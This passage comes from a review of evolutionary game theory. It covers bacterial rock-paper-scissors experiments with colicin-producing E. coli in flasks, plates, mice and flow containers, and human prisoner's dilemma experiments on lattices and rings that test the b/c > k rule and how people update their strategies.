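Both the exact condition and the b/c rule concern which strategy eventually takes over. With random copying, a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors takes over with probability 1/N. Theorists say that selection favours cooperation if payoffs raise this probability above 1/N, which can be a very small effect. For large populations and death-birth updating, the formula by Ohtsuki and colleagues reduces to about

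1/N + w(b − kc)/2

where w is the strength of selection. With 100 players, four neighbours, w = 0.01, b = 0.6 and c = 0.1, the probability rises from 1 to 1.1 percent. Selection favours cooperation, yet the lone cooperator's strategy still dies out in about 99 of 100 runs.

Cooperators and defectors can coexist under stronger selection. Wang and colleagues simulated a game with R = 1, S = 0, T = 1.7 and P = 0 on a 100 × 100 lattice with death-birth updating. At a selection strength of 0.01, the population drifted fairly quickly to a single strategy. At 0.1, it reached a statistically stationary state with both. The probability of eventual takeover does not give the share of cooperators in that state or how long it lasts. Exact calculations at this strength are feasible only on special networks, such as a star, because the computation grows exponentially with population size.

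The probability of takeover is even less informative for cyclic dominance. If rock, paper and scissors start with equal shares at random sites on a finite network where one strategy eventually takes over, then by symmetry each has a one-third chance of being the last survivor. The chance is the same whether the frequencies first stay level for a very long time or swing widely within a few cycles.

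## Experiments with bacteria and people

In a cyclic game with three strategies, a well-mixed population should soon lose all but one, while a large population with local contact should keep all three. Biologists can test this prediction with bacteria, which go through about ten generations a day and can grow either on a surface or in a shaken flask. Experiments with people have mostly used the prisoner's dilemma. They show how players choose their next move, which the models have to assume.

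### Three strains in flasks and on plates

In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and three co-authors published an experiment with three strains of *E. coli*. The first produces a colicin, a protein toxin that kills related bacteria. A few of its cells burst and release the toxin, while the rest are immune to it. The second is sensitive to the toxin, and the third is resistant because a mutation changed the membrane proteins that let the toxin in.

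These proteins also take up nutrients, so resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones. Producers grow more slowly still because they carry the toxin genes. Producers kill sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones, and resistant cells outgrow producers. In contests between two strains on a plate, resistant cells doubled 0.73 times as often as sensitive cells and 1.9 times as often as producers.

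Kerr and colleagues kept the three strains together for seven days, or about 66 generations, in three environments with three replicates each. The plates started with 31 droplets in a hexagonal pattern, each containing one strain chosen at random. Every 24 hours, the researchers moved a sample to fresh food.

| Environment | Daily transfer | Strains detectable after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Shaken flask | a small amount of liquid into a fresh flask | resistant only |
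| Undisturbed plate | one print on velvet, then a fresh plate pressed onto the velvet in the same position | all three |
| Mixed plate | four prints on the velvet at different angles, then a fresh plate | resistant only |

In the flasks, the toxin reached sensitive cells everywhere and killed them. Resistant cells then had no faster-growing rival and replaced the producers.

The flasks and the undisturbed plates differ in more than mixing, since bacteria may behave differently in liquid than on a surface. The mixed plates control for this because they had the same surface, food and daily transfers as the undisturbed plates, but each transfer scrambled the bacteria's positions. The mixed plates lost the same two strains as the flasks, so the loss must come from mixing. Scrambling the positions once a day was enough to cause it, even though the cells grew undisturbed between transfers.

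Photographs of the undisturbed plates showed resistant patches advancing into producer patches, and producer patches advancing into sensitive ones. Any advance of sensitive patches into resistant ones was invisible because the two looked alike. However, the sensitive strain did not steadily decline, so it was probably gaining ground from the resistant strain.

*Spatial structure* (Bäcker, Doekes and colleagues, 2026) still cites the experiment by Kerr and colleagues as a leading example of how local contact changes the outcome of evolution. The experiment is strong evidence that mixing eliminates strains, but weaker evidence of lasting coexistence. In the lattice model by Reichenbach and colleagues, a site takes about 61 time units to complete a cycle. If one unit is a generation, the experiment lasted only about one cycle. Kerr and colleagues stopped after a week because sensitive bacteria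 had begun to produce new resistant mutants, which the model leaves out.

### The same cycle in mice

In 2004, Benjamin Kirkup and Margaret Riley looked for the cycle in living animals. They gave mice an antibiotic that removed competing bacteria from the gut, then fed each mouse one of the three strains. Three mice, one with each strain, shared a cage and could pass bacteria to one another. The researchers ran two experiments of 12 cages each, with a different colicin in each.

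In each mouse, one strain nearly always dominated, so Kirkup and Riley tracked which strain replaced which. With colicin E1, they counted at least 98 replacements in 12 weeks. These tended to follow the predicted cycle, in which producers replace sensitive bacteria, resistant bacteria replace producers, and sensitive bacteria replace resistant ones.

With colicin E2, the sensitive strain disappeared too quickly for Kirkup and Riley to test the last of these steps, so they put one mouse carrying sensitive bacteria into each cage where the resistant strain had taken over. The sensitive strain then took over in 11 of 16 mice, a result just short of statistical significance.

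The strains replaced one another in cyclic order but did not coexist for long. In the first experiment, producers had vanished from all but two cages by week seven. Diversity disappeared fastest within individual mice, more slowly within cages, and most slowly across the whole set of cages.

The lattice models predict this result for very small grids. Each mouse acts much like a single site, so a cage has only three sites. Wild mice live in territorial groups of 5 to 100 with little migration between groups, which gives the strains many more places to survive.

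### Testing the survival of the weakest

Kerr's strains compete in different ways, one by killing and two by growing faster, which makes their strengths hard to compare. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* (Liao, Miano and colleagues, 2020) describes three engineered strains that all kill with toxins and grow at similar rates. Each strain is immune to its own toxin and to one of the other two. The researchers named the strains by colour and measured how long each took to eliminate the strain it kills on a plate.

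| Attacker | Victim | Time to eliminate the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | less than 5 days |
| Green | Blue | 6 days |
| Blue | Red | 7 days |

Blue is therefore the weakest strain. Liao and colleagues mixed the three strains in equal amounts, spread them on plates at five densities, and moved them to fresh plates every day. Blue took over four of the plates. On the fifth, all three strains survived for the full 30 days, because a small patch of green escaped red's first attack and later spread into blue.

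Blue could have won because it was the weakest, or because its victim was red, the strongest. Liao and colleagues tested these explanations by swapping the immunity genes, which reversed the cycle without changing the relative strengths of the toxins. Red now killed blue, blue killed green, and green killed red. If blue had first won because it attacked the strongest strain, green should have won this time, but blue won again.

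The formula for a mixed population helps explain this result. In the reversed cycle, red should be the rarest strain, because its victim, blue, is the weakest attacker. Red is therefore likely to die out first, and blue then beats green.

However, the weakest strain does not always win. In lattice simulations by Liao and colleagues, the middle strain was the most likely winner if its toxin was nearly as weak as the weakest strain's. If its toxin was somewhat stronger, all three strains could coexist. The strongest strain never won when the strains started evenly spread, but it could win if it started in the centre of three concentric rings, where the middle strain shielded it from the weakest.

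Liao and colleagues conclude that cyclic competition does not preserve diversity in the long run if the competitors are unequal. They argue that Kerr's experiment was too short to reveal this. Their criticism of its length is fair, but their plates do not establish the general conclusion. In simulations by Avelino and colleagues, three species with very unequal attack rates coexisted on lattices of 1,000 × 1,000 sites. A plate 10 centimetres wide may have too few independent regions for such species to coexist. Liao and colleagues also used only one plate at each density, so their one case of coexistence is not enough to estimate how often it happens.

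Competitors can also evolve to be weaker. *Bacteria develop restraint for survival in a rock-paper-scissors community* (2011) describes University of Washington research in which restraint improved bacteria's chances of survival in some structured communities by letting their competitors survive too. The research does not settle whether selection between communities causes this restraint, and Mansfield found no evidence in simulations that it does.

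### When food changes the game

The payoffs in a bacterial game depend on what the bacteria eat. Hol, Voges and colleagues (2014), in *Nutrient-responsive regulation determines biodiversity in a colicin-mediated bacterial community*, grew a producer, a sensitive and a resistant strain in a row of 85 chambers, each 100 micrometres wide and joined by corridors. Sensitive cells hardly grew on amino acids or a rich broth, but all three strains grew on glucose, even where sensitive cells were less than 20 micrometres from producers.

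On glucose, many producers made the toxin but few burst to release it, so sensitive cells were largely safe. This, rather than a rock-paper-scissors cycle, let the three strains coexist. When Hol and colleagues used a mutant producer that could not hold back the toxin, diversity collapsed on food that had previously supported all three strains. Finding the three types together in nature is therefore not enough to show that a cycle maintains them.

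The distance the toxin travels matters too. In the rich broth, Hol and colleagues also started the producers at one end of the row and the other two strains at the opposite end. All three grew to high densities, with an empty zone several hundred micrometres wide between the producers and the rest. A single chamber is narrower than this zone, so a toxin with that reach could kill sensitive cells anywhere in a chamber, as if the chamber were well mixed.

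### Two weeks without a clear cycle

Kuhn, Junier and colleagues (2023), in *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains*, tested the effects of food and toxin removal. They grew the three kinds of strain for 14 days in 3D-printed containers holding 1 millilitre of liquid. Fresh food flowed through continuously, and bacteria could form films on the surfaces. They ran five replicates of each combination of three food mixtures and two flow rates, for a total of 30 cultures.

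The strains met the conditions for cyclic dominance in all three mixtures. Sensitive cells grew fastest and producers slowest, and liquid from a producer culture killed more than 40 percent of sensitive cells within half an hour. But Kuhn and colleagues saw neither clear cycles nor long-term coexistence.

| Amino acids relative to glucose | Result over two weeks |
|---|---|
| High | producers above 80% after the first day |
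| Intermediate | different courses in different replicates |
| Low | producers never above 10%; sensitive cells ahead with fast flow, resistant cells with slow flow |

The food had a large effect partly because ten times as many producers released toxin in the high amino acid mixture as in the low one. The flow mattered because it washed toxin away. With slow flow and few amino acids, toxin remained in the container, so resistant cells kept gaining on sensitive ones for several days after the producers had crashed. Moving bacteria to fresh plates every day, as Kerr and Liao did, removes this leftover toxin and so hides its effect.

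The missing cycles alone do not contradict the lattice models. Kuhn and colleagues took one sample a day from each container, so they could have missed cycles shorter than a day. Each sample also combined bacteria from different places, whose local cycles could have cancelled out. We would expect steady overall frequencies on a large lattice for the same reason.

The poor prospects for coexistence are a bigger problem. Few strains died out completely, but a strain's share of the population often came so close to zero that Kuhn and colleagues judged the coexistence to be temporary.

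Their simulations suggest that the toxin spread too easily. On a 200 × 200 lattice where cells never moved, the strains coexisted longest when the toxin spread at an intermediate speed. If it spread everywhere at once, sensitive cells died at random across the lattice. Resistant cells could fill the gaps as easily as producers and grew faster. If the toxin hardly spread at all, producers could not clear enough space around their patches.

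Keeping the bacteria in place is therefore not enough if their toxin mixes freely. The shared resource in Lin and Weitz's game had a similar effect.

Bacteria in natural communities may often interact more locally than those in these containers. According to Bäcker and colleagues, many substances that bacteria exchange act over only a few cell lengths, because neighbouring cells absorb them quickly. Signals that cells do not absorb can reach several hundred micrometres. The same population could therefore be local for one kind of interaction and nearly well mixed for another.

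### People on a lattice

Experiments with people have tested whether fixed neighbours help cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. For *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Arne Traulsen and co-authors placed people in groups of 16 on a virtual 4 × 4 lattice with opposite edges joined. Each person played 25 rounds against four neighbours, making one choice per round that applied to all four. After every round, players saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned.

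The full experiment in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) had 400 players. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in 10 groups the players changed places after every round. The study found no significant difference between the two arrangements. Cooperation declined in both, and median earnings were 15.40 euros with fixed neighbours and 15.00 euros with changing ones.

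A lattice of 16 players leaves little room for clusters. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, therefore put 169 volunteers on a 13 × 13 lattice, where each had eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. This is Nowak and May's game without self-interaction, at a temptation of 10/7 (about 1.43). The same volunteers played all three parts of the experiment in a row.

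| Part | Neighbours | Rounds | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fixed | 47 | above 50% | about 20% |
| 2 | new every round | 60 | about 20% | about 20% |
| 3 | fixed, in new positions | 58 | 32% | about 20% |

Players with fixed neighbours tried to establish cooperation but failed within about 25 rounds. Everyone played the parts of the experiment in the same order, so experience from earlier parts may have affected the later ones. But it cannot explain the first decline in cooperation, which happened before any reshuffling.

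The result is far from what unconditional imitation predicts. At this temptation, a 3 × 3 block of cooperators among defectors grows into ever larger squares. When Grujić and colleagues simulated unconditional imitation on a 13 × 13 lattice with the same payoffs, cooperation either disappeared or rose to nearly 100 percent, never settling near 20 percent.

### How people choose their next move

The 169-player experiment gave no clear evidence that players copied successful neighbours. More than 70 percent of choices matched the previous choice of the best-paid player nearby, but with only two options, many matches happen by chance. The researchers found about as many matches when they kept each player's sequence of choices but randomly rearranged the players' positions in the data. In questionnaires afterwards, nobody reported copying the best-paid neighbour.

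The experiment with groups of 16 gave a slightly different result. About 75 percent of choices matched those of the best-paid neighbour, a little more than expected by chance. But defection was almost always the best-paid choice nearby, so anyone who defected looked like an imitator, whatever their reason. Players were also more likely to switch strategies when the best-paid neighbour with the other strategy had a larger lead, which resembles the Fermi rule.

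Yet players often switched even when all four neighbours had made the same choice as they had. Copying cannot explain these switches, and *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* reports that they are more frequent than many models assume. They especially damage clusters, because a cooperator surrounded by cooperators may suddenly defect. When Grujić and colleagues simulated imitation with this much random switching, a lattice did not promote cooperation, even in much larger populations.

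In both experiments, people who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate if many of their neighbours had, and sometimes less likely. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation, because a player's response depends on their own last choice.

People also differed greatly in their strategies. In the last part of the 169-player experiment, 91 players were conditional cooperators, 69 always or mostly defected, and only 9 always or mostly cooperated. A model in which everyone follows the same rule reproduced the average level of cooperation but not the spread of earnings.

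The two experiments gave different results on whether fixed neighbours change this behaviour. In the 169-player experiment, players responded differently when their neighbours changed every round, which suggests that they normally cooperate in the hope of a return. In the groups of 16, players responded in much the same way whether their neighbours were fixed or changing. The difference could come from the number of neighbours, the payoffs, or the experience that the 169 players had gained in the first part.

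### Why one experiment found a benefit

*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) argued that earlier experiments had used unfavourable payoffs. Under the b/c rule, cooperation spreads only if the ratio of benefit to cost, b/c, exceeds the number of neighbours, k. In Traulsen's experiment, b/c was 3 and k was 4.

For games without a simple benefit and cost, Rand and colleagues replaced b/c with

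(R + T − P − S)/(P + T − R − S)

In the 169-player experiment, R = 7, T = 10 and S = P = 0, so this equals 17/3, or about 5.7, which is less than the eight neighbours each player had.

Researchers tested the rule on rings, where each player had the same number of neighbours on either side. In the first experiment, 109 students played for 50 rounds in groups of about eight, with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. Cooperation stayed high and stable when players kept the same neighbours, but declined when they changed places every round.

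In the second experiment, 1,163 people played online for 15 rounds in groups of about 24. Rand and colleagues set b/c and k each to 2, 4 or 6. In the second half of the game, cooperation held steady in the combinations where b/c was greater than k and kept falling in the others. It also fell when b/c was greater than k but players changed places every round and so had new neighbours.

| Experiment | Neighbours, k | b/c or its equivalent | Stable, high cooperation with fixed neighbours |
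|---|---|---|---|
| 400 people in groups of 16 (2010) | 4 | 3 | no |
| 169 people on one lattice (2010) | 8 | 5.7 | no |
| High-school students on a lattice (2012) | 4 | 5.7 | no |
| 109 students on rings (2014) | 2 | 6 | yes |
| 1,163 people on rings (2014) | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | only if b/c > k |

The third row is an exception. Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also tried a network where some students had more neighbours than others, averaging 3.13, and again found no stable cooperation. Rand and colleagues point out that each network had only one group, and suggest that younger players may have experimented more.

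The second explanation is plausible because random switching raises the b/c needed for cooperation. In the ring experiments with b/c greater than k, cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 5.1 percent of the time. At that rate, the theoretical minimum b/c for players with four neighbours is 4.99. The students' value of 5.7 is only slightly higher, so a little more random switching could have prevented cooperation. Nobody has tested this directly with the same payoffs and older players.

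The ring experiments support the b/c rule as a prediction but do not show that people copy higher-earning neighbours. In the first experiment, cooperation had a cost of 1 and a benefit of 6 per neighbour. A cooperator at the edge of a cluster therefore earns 4, while the defector next to it earns 6. A person in that position who compared only these two payoffs would defect, but one who copied the highest-earning neighbour would keep cooperating, because a cooperator inside the cluster earns 10.

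The b/c > k rule can also be explained without copying. Cooperating costs kc in total and one cooperating neighbour returns b, so a single cooperating neighbour covers the cost if b/c is greater than k. Rand and colleagues note that people who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would therefore follow the same rule.

In models of reinforcement learning, players likewise repeat choices that worked well for them and abandon those that did not, without looking at anyone else's payoff. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compared several ways of updating behaviour and found that only reinforcement learning reproduced all the experimental outcomes considered. In *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, players who compare their payoffs with an aspiration level produce moody conditional cooperation, with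 or without a network.

Reinforcement learning can explain both the failures and the benefit that Rand and colleagues found. In the simulations in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, players with two fixed neighbours cooperated more than players with changing neighbours when b/c was 6, but not when it was 2. It is therefore unsafe to assume that people copy one another, even in experiments whose results agree with models based on copying.

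### Do people cycle?

A few experiments have looked for cycles in groups without a lattice. In 2003, Dirk Semmann, Hans-Jürgen Krambeck and Manfred Milinski let students contribute to a public goods game, free ride or stay out as loners. The researchers manipulated what players saw of earlier choices. The most popular choice soon became staying out when free riders seemed most common, contributing when loners seemed most common, and free riding when contributors seemed most common. The theory of optional participation predicts this order. On average, a substantial level of cooperation survived.

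Experiments with rock-paper-scissors have given mixed results. In 2014, Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins reported on groups of eight in which everyone played against the whole group continuously. Clear cycles appeared when players could change their choices only gradually, but they were weak or absent when the game ran in separate rounds. That year, Zhijian Wang, Bin Xu and Hai-Jun Zhou also found small but persistent cycles in groups of six who met in random pairs for 300 rounds. They attributed these cycles to players responding differently to a win, a loss and a tie.

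None of these experiments tested whether local contact makes the cycles level out, and no laboratory study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare local with random matching in a cyclic game. Groups of six or eight are too small to test this, because distant regions must be able to reach different points in the cycle. A lattice of 169 people would be a better start. Since people can return to a strategy that nobody is using, the experiment would have to compare the size of the swings rather than which strategies survive.
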